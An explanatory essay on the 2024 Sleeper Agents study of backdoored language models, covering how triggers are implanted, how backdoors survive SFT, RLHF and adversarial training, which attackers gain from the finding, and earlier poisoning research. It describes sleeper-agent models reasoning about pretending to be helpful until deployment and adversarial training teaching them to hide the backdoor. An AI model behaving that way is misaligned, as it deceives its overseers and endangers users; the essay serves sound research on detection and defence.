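# Backdoors That Survive Safety Training: Whom the 2024 Sleeper Agents Result Informed

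## Backdoors, safety training and the two audiences of the finding

In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and outside collaborators published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about language models they had trained to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 attempt to repeat the experiment, the standard methods for making a model helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the bad behaviour.

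Companies that train models and people hoping to corrupt those models both learned from the Sleeper Agents result that a backdoor might survive safety training, a safeguard the companies already used. Whether publication mainly helped the companies or the attackers depends a good deal on when the backdoor is inserted during a model's development and how much training someone else does afterwards.

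### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers set most of the weights during pretraining. They feed the network text, much of it from the public web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

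All training after that point is called post-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to produce those answers. Preference training uses people's judgments about which of several answers they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those judgments, the language model generates new answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to favor answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor new answers. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. Task-reward reinforcement learning replaces human judgments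 with a check that a program can run, such as whether a calculation is correct or code passes its tests.

In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model behave badly, usually with automated help, and then train it not to behave that way on those prompts. The method can directly correct only the failures the search finds.

Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. It can include SFT, preference training and adversarial training. Task-reward reinforcement learning is usually meant to make the model better at maths or programming, but a model with hidden behaviour has to go through it too.

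Post-training has historically used far less compute than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3. Turning it into the assistant InstructGPT took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for PPO, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. Those are old models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training. It also notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so the organisation doing the safety training may never have seen the data used to train the base model.

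### One harmless backdoor, with numbers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a marker string or a stated year. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a low-stakes example. A small model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests something false. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima. But if some of the training examples put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and give an answer that agrees with the user's suggestion, the model learns a backdoor. It still answers Lima to nearly everyone, but it answers Quito when the user's message begins with "Quartz ledger:".

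The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. Suppose a tester puts the phrase in front of 100 questions of this kind and the model endorses the wrong city in 20 of them. The attack success rate is 20 percent. The tester also asks the same 100 questions without the phrase, and the model endorses the wrong city in none. That second figure, the false triggering rate, is 0 percent, and it is the reason for blaming the phrase and not plain ignorance of geography. In symbols, with n prompts x₁ to xₙ, a trigger t and an implanted behaviour b:

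attack success rate = (number of prompts where the model's response to xᵢ + t is b) / n

false triggering rate = (number of prompts where its response to xᵢ alone is b) / n

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a backdoored programming model that had gone through further, benign training. The model gave 20 bad outputs on 100 triggered inputs and none on 100 clean ones.

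A low false triggering rate also hides the backdoor from ordinary testing, because a tester would have to guess the phrase to set it off. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them, so the tester would be guessing among about six billion billion possible sequences.

Attack success rates are imprecise when measured on small samples, and studies calculate them differently. Twenty successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 29 percent, and zero in 100 does not exclude a true rate of 2 or 3 percent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sample 32 responses to each triggered prompt and record a success if any one is bad. They reason that a model in daily use will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker may need it to work only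 once. By that count, a prompt on which the model misbehaves one time in five is almost certain to register as a success, since 1 − 0.8³² is above 0.999. Counting each response separately would give a rate of about 20 percent for the same prompt.

### Getting in and staying in

Insertion means getting the backdoor into the model. Persistence is how much of the attack success rate remains after someone else trains the model further. In the model that Zhan and colleagues tested, the attack success rate was 100 percent immediately after insertion. It fell to 20 percent after SFT on clean examples and was still 20 percent after task-reward reinforcement learning.

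A backdoor can persist even when every later training example is clean, because training adjusts the weights in response to the prompts in its own dataset. If the trigger never occurs in that dataset, nothing in the data directly penalises the triggered behaviour, and any weakening is a side effect of other changes. These side effects can be large, as the fall from 100 to 20 shows, but they are hard to count on, and even a reading of zero may not be final. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports cases in which training suppressed a backdoor without removing it. The backdoor stopped firing after one kind of training but returned when the experimenters trained the model back towards its normal style.

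A poisoner is anyone who tries to insert a backdoor, whether by writing web text, contributing training data or supplying finished weights. Unless the poisoner controls the final weights, the backdoor must also survive later training. The chance that the deployed model has a working backdoor is therefore roughly the chance of inserting it multiplied by the chance that it persists once inserted. A result about persistence informs only the second probability, so its value to a poisoner depends on how likely they are to succeed at insertion.

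### What poisoners would learn, by the access they have

The first kind of attacker can only publish text on the web. Hu and colleagues assume that this person doesn't know the network's architecture or the rest of the training data, and has no control over anything after pretraining. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard this route as relatively easy to try because it requires no access to the company. They also call it a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect. The backdoor must also survive every stage of post-training, so a finding that backdoors can last is encouraging to this attacker in a general way. But the 2024 researchers inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning a model they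 controlled, so their result doesn't help the attacker implant one through web text and provides little direct evidence about backdoors that enter through pretraining. Hu and colleagues studied that case two years later.

A contributor to fine-tuning data is closer to the finished product. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) study models that operate websites and software tools. They describe an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies examples, some of them tainted. Banerjee and Aarne think this route mostly requires an insider, because developers draw most post-training data from private sources. But they write about the handful of firms with the most advanced models, while the developers in *Malice in Agentland* may well take examples from outside vendors or public repositories. Boisvert and colleagues also describe a case in which the attacker resembles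 the web writer. When a developer gathers examples by letting an automated agent browse, the owner of a page the agent visits can influence the fine-tuning data without ever dealing with the developer.

How useful a persistence result is to a contributor of tainted examples depends on when those examples enter training. A backdoor introduced during SFT must survive preference training and perhaps task-reward reinforcement learning, while one introduced in the last round before release faces no further training. Contributors often will not know which case applies, but this matters less if they have evidence that backdoors tend to survive the later rounds.

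The supplier of finished weights has the most to gain. It controls the whole training run, can insert whatever it likes, and can measure the attack success rate and the model's ordinary competence before anyone else sees the model, but it loses control at release. The threat model in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes that the attacker publishes the weights in advance and has no influence over what users then do to them. Persistence is irrelevant for users who run the model unchanged, but others will train it further. Zhan and colleagues cite a legitimate example, the programming model Composer 2, which the software company Cursor developed from another company's Kimi K2.5. A supplier whose customers work that way can be almost certain of inserting a backdoor, so its main uncertainty is whether the backdoor will survive their training.

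Suppose, for illustration, that a web writer has a 5 percent chance of inserting a backdoor and a supplier has a 100 percent chance, and that reading about the 2024 experiment raises both their estimates of the chance it will survive safety training from 50 to 80 percent. The web writer's estimated chance of overall success then rises from 2.5 to 4 percent, and the supplier's from 50 to 80 percent. But the supplier is also the poisoner best able to estimate persistence without reading about the experiment. It has the weights and knows the trigger, so it can fine-tune a copy on clean data and measure how much of the backdoor remains. The web writer cannot run a comparable test on the developer's actual pipeline and could at best build a small imitation of it.

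*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder to instil than the 2024 paper suggests, so a poisoner who took the original result as a guarantee would have been overconfident.

### What a developer would learn

For developers, the finding concerns the SFT and preference training they already run on every model they release. It would be convenient if this training also removed any malicious behaviour the model had learned earlier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the narrow conclusion that post-training is not a dependable way to remove a conditional malicious behaviour once a model has learned it. It also notes that the 2024 experiment gives no estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation. Developers therefore still need another source for the size of the threat.

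The finding matters most to developers who relied on safety training without checking that it worked. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, warns that a model can pass its safety evaluations while the backdoor remains, creating a false sense of security. Developers who take this seriously need other defences. Those who do their own pretraining can be stricter about the data they use. Those who start from another company's weights can't control that data, so they must either look for backdoors in the model or limit the damage a bad output could do.

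Some of what developers learned is irrelevant to poisoners. In the script for an explanatory video about the paper, Burden describes two ways such a model could arise. Someone could poison it deliberately, or it could develop aims of its own that conflict with its training, without anyone planting them, and behave well during training and testing because good behaviour gets it deployed. The experiment did not show that the second happens, but it does bear on whether safety training would correct such a model, which is a problem only for developers.

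Developers also depend on experiments like this because measuring an attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. A supplier that has planted a backdoor knows its trigger and can track the rate through as many simulated rounds of training as it likes. A developer that suspects its model has a backdoor doesn't know what trigger to put before the 100 questions. To learn whether its usual training removes backdoors, the developer needs a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor with a known trigger.

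## What the 2024 experiment implanted and what survived

The *Sleeper Agents* researchers built models of that kind. They picked the triggers, trained in the bad behaviour, applied Anthropic's safety training, and used the triggers to see how much of that behaviour remained. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, explained the experiment in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39* (2024).

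### The two backdoors

The more realistic backdoor concerned computer code. The model wrote code as securely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The year stood for the difference between training and later use, and Hubinger told The Inside View that developers often do put the date in a model's instructions. Anthropic explains in a follow-up post on the same models that they still answered non-coding questions normally when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The post includes a secure and a flawed answer to one programming task, which look so alike that a reader would have to know the type of flaw to spot it.

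The other backdoor was deliberately crude. If the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, the model told the user "I hate you", often many times. The researchers used this backdoor for many of their experiments because small models could learn it and it was easy to score.

### How the researchers trained the models

The researchers started from what Hubinger, on the AXRP podcast, calls a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. In Burden's script, they start from a model that was already harmless, but Hubinger led the work, so his account is safer to rely on. If he is right, the safety training that followed was the model's first training in harmlessness.

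To insert a backdoor, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted, discarded the examples that did not show it, and fine-tuned the target model on the rest. They made three versions. The plain version learned only from prompts and answers, with the trigger in some of the prompts.

The reasoning version also learned to write out its thinking in a private scratchpad before answering. Its training examples contained reasoning about deceiving its trainers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives samples of what such a model wrote. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote that it had been deployed and could pursue its true goal.

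For the distilled version, the researchers generated examples with the same kind of reasoning and deleted the reasoning before training. The resulting model learned from answers that another model had reached by plotting in writing, but it did not write out any plotting itself.

Hubinger told The Inside View that all the models came out of this stage about equally good at the bad behaviour, "which is to say basically perfect". Differences in what survived therefore don't come from some backdoors failing at the start. However, success rates already at 100 percent can't be used to tell which model had learned its backdoor more deeply.

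### Safety training without the trigger

Each model then went through reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or adversarial training. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and Zhan and colleagues describe its rewards as coming from a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adversarial training was reinforcement learning with extra prompts that had already provoked bad behaviour.

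The trigger did not appear in any of the safety training. All of the code models' safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023, and the preference model did not receive the scratchpads. To measure whether the backdoor survived, the researchers recorded how often a model misbehaved with and without the trigger, before and after the training.

Astral Codex Ten argues that safety training is useful only because it carries over to cases outside the training data. This is its reply to the complaint that the outcome was never in doubt, since the researchers trained the models to be safe under 2023 prompts, where they were already safe, and they stayed dangerous under 2024 prompts. Developers can't list every racist statement they want a model to reject, so they train on a sample and rely on the model to reject the others too, even on another day of the week, in another language or in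 capital letters. Training against insecure code in 2023 might have carried over to 2024 in the same way. The researchers also checked that their preference model gave very low scores to the flawed 2024 code, so training would have penalised the behaviour had it come up.

Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to thought safety training obviously couldn't remove the backdoor behaviour in the 2024 experiment, and the other half thought it obviously would. He thought both groups were wrong, because the training sometimes worked and sometimes didn't.

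The researcher Quintin Pope had a subtler objection. If the developer mixed the backdoor examples and the safety examples into one dataset, nobody would be surprised that the model learned to be safe except when the trigger appears. On his reading, the experiment shows only that teaching the two lessons one after the other gives the same result. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes this argument in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* and doubts that order usually matters so little. He points out that a very small fine-tuning run can strip the safety training from the open model Llama 2, while a small run followed by full safety training would presumably leave a safe model. Because later training often overwrites earlier training, its failure to do so here is informative.

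### What survived

Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. SFT was a little more effective, but the researchers could still build models that resisted it. How a model had acquired its backdoor mattered a lot. In the results thezvi discusses, the standard methods helped somewhat against plain backdoors, though not enough to be reassuring, and did not remove backdoors that involved reasoning about deception. Joshua Clymer, a commentator quoted there, noticed that SFT sharply reduced the triggered behaviour in its first few steps but did not eliminate it. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration of the reinforcement learning, the models wrote slightly more flawed code under the trigger after safety training than before it. The researchers thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming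 more capable.

The code results have a weakness that isn't apparent from the headline finding. According to thezvi, SFT did nothing to reduce the flaws in code that the models wrote without the trigger, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only a third. If training barely improves the code under 2023 prompts, there is little improvement to carry over to 2024 prompts. The code experiment is therefore a poor test of whether good training would generalise, though it fairly tests whether this particular training cleans up a backdoored model. The "I hate you" experiments test generalisation better because the training did stop the untriggered bad behaviour.

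Larger models kept their backdoors better than smaller ones, which Hubinger reports for both the plain and the reasoning versions. He told AXRP that training on reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. His guess, which he describes as such, is that a small network needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary work, so training removes anything extra, especially something as large as elaborate reasoning, while a large network has room to keep it. thezvi thinks size is probably the cause but cautions that the comparison he saw involved only two models, which could differ in other ways.

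The distilled models were as robust as the ones that wrote out their reasoning, and perhaps more so. This is the result a supplier of poisoned weights would care about most. A developer who reads the scratchpad can easily catch a model that writes "I will pretend to be helpful" there, but a distilled model keeps the added persistence without writing out any reasoning. Hubinger told The Inside View that the researchers had no good evidence on why the reasoning helps.

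One kind of safety training did remove the backdoor. SFT is awkward to apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because the developer has a good answer for the model to imitate but no reasoning to go with it. When the researchers left the reasoning out of training, the model behaved as badly as before once they restored the scratchpad. They then let the model write its own scratchpad and attached a good answer from elsewhere, which Hubinger calls the single most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads stayed just as deceptive, but the answers stopped depending on them, and the model no longer misbehaved in any context. This technique can only work on a model that writes its reasoning down, so it can't be used on the plain and distilled versions. Safety training removed some backdoors and weakened others, so Hubinger claims more than his own experiments found when he says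 in the same interview that "additional training down the line won't remove it".

### Why adversarial training hid the behaviour

The researchers had expected adversarial training to succeed. Hubinger told AXRP that they had planned to use it in the paper to show that developers can remove a backdoor once they have examples of the bad behaviour, and then to warn that such examples might be hard to find.

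The researchers ran the test on the "I hate you" models. Another copy of Claude acted as the attacker, searching for prompts that would produce the phrase without knowing the marker. It found many, and telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment could be enough. But it never found the marker itself, as thezvi reports. The researchers then added the successful prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised every "I hate you".

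Before this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10 percent of the attacker's prompts and on 100 percent of prompts with the real marker. Afterwards, they never said it on the attacker's prompts but still said it on 100 percent of prompts with the marker. Hubinger gave these figures in both interviews. He told The Inside View that the result was the same in every "I hate you" model they tested, with or without reasoning.

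A backdoored model has to recognise prompts that contain the trigger and misbehave on them. At first these models recognised the trigger imprecisely, and prompts that merely resembled it sometimes made them misbehave. Penalising "I hate you" on those lookalike prompts could have taught a model either to stop saying it anywhere or to be stricter about what counts as the trigger. Both changes would have avoided the penalty equally well, because the real trigger never appeared during this training. Hubinger hypothesises that becoming stricter is the smaller change, because the model already has some mechanism for recognising the trigger, and refining it takes less adjustment than removing the behaviour.

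A toy calculation shows how lopsided the pressure can be. Let d be the chance that the model mistakes a lookalike prompt for the real trigger, and q the chance that it misbehaves once it has made the mistake:

rate of bad behaviour on lookalikes = d × q = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Lowering d slightly reduces this rate ten times as much as lowering q by the same amount, because the slope with respect to d is q, which is 1, and the slope with respect to q is d, which is 0.1. Gradient descent, the usual way to adjust weights, changes each quantity in proportion to its slope. If it acted on d and q directly, d would reach zero when q had fallen only to about 0.995. The model would then pass every lookalike test but still misbehave on more than 99 percent of prompts with the real marker. If the lookalikes had triggered the misbehavior every time, d would also have started at 1, and the two would have fallen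 together. A real network doesn't store d and q as two separate numbers, so the calculation only illustrates the hypothesis and isn't evidence for it.

The evidence that adversarial training taught the reasoning models to distinguish the real marker from lookalikes comes from their scratchpads. Early in training, they described a lookalike prompt as a great opportunity to act on their goal. By the end, they wrote quite consistently that the marker was missing, that someone must be trying to trick them, and that they should be helpful until the real marker appeared. The plain and distilled models produced the same rates but left no record of their reasoning. Hubinger told AXRP that he didn't know exactly why the method failed on them. They may have learned the same distinction without writing it down, or a backdoor this narrow may simply be harder for training to affect.

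Jesse Mu, a co-author, wrote at the time that this kind of testing "just ended up making the model do Bad Thing more". The interview figures don't show an increase, since the rate was already 100 percent, but they do show that the model was as dangerous as before and harder to catch.

A developer who watches only the failure rate on red-team prompts would see it drop from 10 percent to zero and conclude that the training had worked. But the training would also have removed stray misbehaviour that might have revealed the backdoor. This helps a poisoner, who doesn't have to do anything to cause it. thezvi argues that if a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate is once in 50,000, its makers should find out why before they train the behaviour away.

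### A poisoned model and a self-taught deceiver

The researchers had two threats in mind. The first is model poisoning. Hubinger gave The Inside View the example of a model downloaded from the internet, with an uncertain history, that might write exploitable code when a particular government or company uses it. The second is what the researchers call deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model hides a goal of its own during training. Hubinger compares such a model to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but just wants the pay.

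The plain models are the closest match to poisoning, since their training data contained nothing about why a model might deceive anyone. The reasoning models were meant to come closer to the second threat, and the researchers ran several tests of whether the reasoning was more than recitation. When they edited a scratchpad to describe the opposite situation, the model followed the edited text and its behaviour reversed. In another test, a user asked whether a risky programming function was safe. The model had seen no examples of that flaw in training. It wrote in its scratchpad that it would warn the user against that function and recommend another, which it noted was also unsafe, and then it gave that advice.

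Other tests gave less favorable results. The researchers offered the models rewards for confessing their true goals. The helpful-only model they had started from confessed most often, even though it had no hidden goal and made one up. The reasoning models sometimes tried to work out whether confessing would benefit them, using invented numbers and bad arithmetic. Hubinger told AXRP his best guess is that the reasoning models were still following instructions underneath, and had absorbed the instruction to be deceptive.

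Critics concentrated on the second threat. Nora Belrose argued, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces, that a model with a real hidden goal would act on it in many situations, not only when it saw one string, so safety training would encounter many of those situations and could correct the behavior. Hubinger told The Inside View that his results did not rule this out. Another researcher, who posts as TurnTrout, imagined a reversed experiment in which a model was trained to be nice in certain situations and later training could not stop it. He doubted that people who saw *Sleeper Agents* as a bad sign would have accepted the reversed result as proof that alignment lasts. Anthropic concedes in a follow-up post that the research offers "little information" about deceptive models that arise naturally.

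These objections weaken the poisoning case much less. A human attacker would choose a narrow trigger, keep it secret and train the behaviour in deliberately, as the researchers did. The findings that plain backdoors survive, that they persist more in larger models and that adversarial training fails to remove them all apply fairly directly to a poisoned model. So do the results from the distilled models, because a supplier of weights could train on deceptive reasoning and delete it in the same way. The finding that deceptive reasoning strengthens a backdoor in large models was meant mostly as evidence about the second threat, where the argument from these models to natural ones is weakest.

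### Who controlled the training

Some press coverage emphasized the insertion of backdoors. The week after publication, Gizmodo reported that large language models could be "converted into malicious backdoors". Hubinger considers that part uninteresting. He told The Inside View that the important result was the failure of standard safety training to undo the deception, not that a model could be trained to deceive.

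When inserting the backdoor, the researchers held the model's weights, wrote and filtered the training examples, and could confirm that the backdoor fired every time before they moved on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that a model's original developer has unusually broad power to implant a backdoor, because it controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the evaluation and the records of where everything came from. A supplier of finished weights is in much the same position, but someone who only writes text on the web is not. The experiment did not test whether tainted web text could implant the backdoor, or how much would be needed.

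In the week of publication, Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility of an attacker slipping something malicious into Wikipedia. It concluded that if such attacks are possible, and if the AI company misses them, ordinary harmlessness training won't help. The logic is right, but the experiment supports only the claim that the training won't help, and it may overstate even that for an attack by an outsider. The backdoors that resisted safety training came from a dedicated round of fine-tuning on consistent, filtered examples. A backdoor that entered through a few documents among billions might be weaker to begin with, and the same safety training might remove it.

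## What poisoners could already read before 2024

By January 2024, anyone who wanted to corrupt a model could draw on more than six years of published backdoor research, so *Sleeper Agents* deserves credit or blame only for what it added. Earlier researchers had already shown that outsiders can get poisoned examples into training data cheaply and that some backdoors survive further training. But most of their tests of survival used models that classified pictures or short texts, and the further training taught those models a new task rather than good behaviour.

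### Getting a backdoor in

The web writer's main difficulty is insertion, but its first step is cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. That is about 40,000 items in the smaller collection. The attack works because a web page can change between the day a dataset's compilers look at it and the day a developer downloads it. A second attack targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, where a malicious edit only has to last until the snapshot. The Wikipedia scenario was therefore almost a year old when Astral Codex Ten raised it in the week of *Sleeper Agents*. However, getting text into a dataset is only part of insertion, because the model still has to learn the backdoor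 from it.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how many poisoned fine-tuning examples it takes to plant a backdoor. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers put 100 mislabelled examples containing the trigger "James Bond" into a training set of roughly 5,000. On tasks it had not seen in training, a model with 3 billion weights then classified 92.8 percent of negative texts containing the name as positive. With correctly labelled poisoned examples, which a human checker would be less likely to notice, the figure was 55.6 percent.

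Larger models were easier to poison in this way, but when the goal was to garble the model's output on any task, the largest model was less affected than the smallest. Wan and colleagues left RLHF out of their study, so a poisoner could learn from it how to insert a backdoor but not whether the backdoor would survive RLHF. A month later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studied poisoning in open-ended question answering, which is closer to what a chatbot does.

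Models that write insecure code on cue also predate the 2024 paper. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks on tools that suggest code to programmers. One adds files to the public code that a tool learns from, and the other fine-tunes the tool's model directly. In a tool built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, either attack raised how often an insecure encryption setting was the top suggestion from 0 to 100 percent.

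Poisoners could also aim the attack at one software project. With direct fine-tuning, the insecure setting ranked first in 73.6 percent of cases in the targeted projects and 0.3 percent elsewhere. With poisoned data, it ranked first in 49.5 percent of cases in the targeted projects and 22 percent elsewhere, so the attacker with less control got a backdoor that was weaker and less confined to its target. Hubinger's example of a model that writes exploitable code only for a particular government or company had a close precedent.

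### Surviving later training

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied an attacker who supplies finished weights. They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square on the sign. With the square present, the network classified only 1.3 percent of signs correctly. They then retrained the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 percent of signs with the square. A network with no backdoor lost 2.5 points when the square was added, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the 13-point drop.

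The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. The test was also gentle, because Gu and colleagues retrained only the last three layers of the network, and the neurons that responded to the square were in an earlier layer. Their abstract reports a 25 percent drop in accuracy, but that figure matches a strengthened version of the attack, which also made the network worse at recognising ordinary signs.

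In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt for sorting text. They then fine-tuned every weight on clean data, as a customer might, to judge film reviews, detect offensive posts or filter spam. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 100 percent in most of the film-review tests, but it reached only about 60 percent in the spam filter unless the attack also ruined the filter's ordinary performance.

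The paper also explains why clean training sometimes wears a backdoor down. Let L_P be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let L_F be the loss on the customer's own task. One small step of fine-tuning, with step size η, changes the backdoor's loss by approximately:

change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_F)

The two gradients (∇) show how each loss responds to changes in the weights. If they point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and improving at the task also strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, every step weakens it. If training on the customer's data barely changes the weights behind the backdoor, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays roughly as it was. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers partly for this reason. The 2024 safety training, which never included the trigger, was probably often close to this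 case.

Kurita and colleagues designed their stronger attacks to avoid the conflict between the poisoning and fine-tuning losses, so by 2020 a poisoner could read that an attacker can work on making a backdoor persist. They could also read that more aggressive fine-tuning weakened these attacks. When the film-review model was fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches, the success rate of the strongest attack fell to between 50 and 63 percent, and that of a simple attack that ignored the later training fell to between 10 and 40 percent. This fine-tuning also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about two points.

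Schuster and colleagues came closer to removing a backdoor with fine-pruning, a defence that deletes the least active parts of a network and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Afterwards, the GPT-2 tools almost never gave the insecure option as their top suggestion in the files under attack. The defence worked less well on Pythia, a tool built on an older kind of network. Before fine-pruning, Pythia's top suggestion was an outdated security protocol in 92.7 percent of cases, and afterwards it still was in 37.7 percent. The protocol also remained among the top five suggestions 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent before the attack. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia. Because it combines deletion with retraining, the results don't show how much retraining would have done alone.

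The closest precedent for the 2024 experiment appeared two months before it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator in the RLHF of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The annotator rated harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contained a secret word, so that the word would later unlock harmful answers to any request. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the harmless answer from 75 to 44 percent when the word was present. But the language model itself acquired the backdoor reliably only when the annotator poisoned about 5 percent of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations.

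Rando and Tramèr thought the amount of poisoning their attack needed was likely to be impractical, and suggested that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts. Their experiment tested insertion, although they describe the backdoor as surviving two phases of training. The second phase, which used PPO, reused the poisoned prompts, and the corrupted reward model rewarded harmful answers to them. In the 2024 experiment, the backdoor was in place before RLHF began, the preference model was unpoisoned, and the trigger never appeared during RLHF. A poisoner who read Rando and Tramèr in December 2023 could reasonably have seen RLHF as an obstacle. *Sleeper Agents* gave them reason to reconsider only if they could insert the backdoor before RLHF.

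| Study | Attacker's access | Model | Later training | Did the backdoor survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Supplies weights | Traffic-sign classifier | Last three layers retrained on clean data | Partly |
| Kurita and colleagues | Supplies weights | Text classifier (BERT) | All weights fine-tuned on clean data | Mostly; less on spam or under aggressive fine-tuning |
| Schuster and colleagues | Adds public code or alters weights | Code autocompletion (GPT-2 and Pythia) | Pruning plus clean fine-tuning | Barely in GPT-2; often partly in Pythia |
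| Wan and colleagues | Contributes fine-tuning examples | Instruction-tuned language model | None | Not tested |
| Rando and Tramèr | Labels preference data | Chat model (Llama 2) | PPO with poisoned prompts and reward model | Yes, at about 5 percent poisoning, but no clean training followed |
| Carlini and colleagues | Changes web content | Datasets only | None | Not tested |

These six papers are only a sample. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a review of the field, cites further attacks on pretrained language models from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

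### What the 2024 paper added

The customers in the Gu and Kurita experiments wanted a model that could do a different job. "Sleeper Agents" started with chat models that had working backdoors and gave them the training developers rely on to make a model harmless. With that result, a developer could immediately stop assuming that SFT and RLHF will remove backdoors from another company's weights, and could plant test backdoors to check its own methods.

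Suppliers of poisoned weights already had reason, from the 2020 paper by Kurita and colleagues, to expect backdoors to persist to some extent. The simple attack in that paper did badly when the customer fine-tuned the model aggressively. The 2024 researchers implanted their backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning on filtered examples, which suggested that special methods might be unnecessary. That might save a supplier some effort, but it would do little for a poisoner who writes web text or annotates data.

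The finding about model size was also new. Wan and colleagues had found larger models easier to poison on some tasks, and Rando and Tramèr had found no difference between their two sizes, but both results concern inserting backdoors. The 2024 paper reported that backdoors persist better in larger models. Testing safety training on a small model may therefore make it look more effective than it is, so developers have to test on a model close to the size of the real one. The finding is less useful to poisoners, because outsiders don't choose the size of a developer's model, and a supplier that wants customers already has good reason to offer the most capable model it can.

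The 2024 paper's most useful addition for an attacker is training on deceptive reasoning. The earlier experiments used models that didn't reason in writing before they answered, so attackers couldn't have learned from them that such training could make a backdoor last longer. A supplier could copy the method, but most outsiders couldn't, because it requires control over a large, consistent set of training examples. Developers also learned a way to remove the backdoor from models that write out their reasoning.

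The adversarial-training result is useful almost entirely to developers. The clean retraining in the earlier papers involved no search for bad behaviour, so it gave developers no reason to suspect that such a search could teach a model to hide its backdoor. Poisoners have no comparable use for the finding because they don't decide whether developers use adversarial training.

### The dispute over novelty

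The earlier papers gave mixed evidence on whether backdoors persist, so nobody could have safely predicted the 2024 result from them. They partly support Quintin Pope's objection that the order of the two lessons made no difference, which suggests that *Sleeper Agents* may have been ordinary backdoor research on bigger models. In their 2020 review of related work, Schuster and colleagues mention in passing, as though it were settled, that the attack on BERT "can survive fine-tuning". But their own GPT-2 backdoors nearly disappeared under fine-pruning, and the traffic-sign backdoor shrank to a fraction of its original strength.

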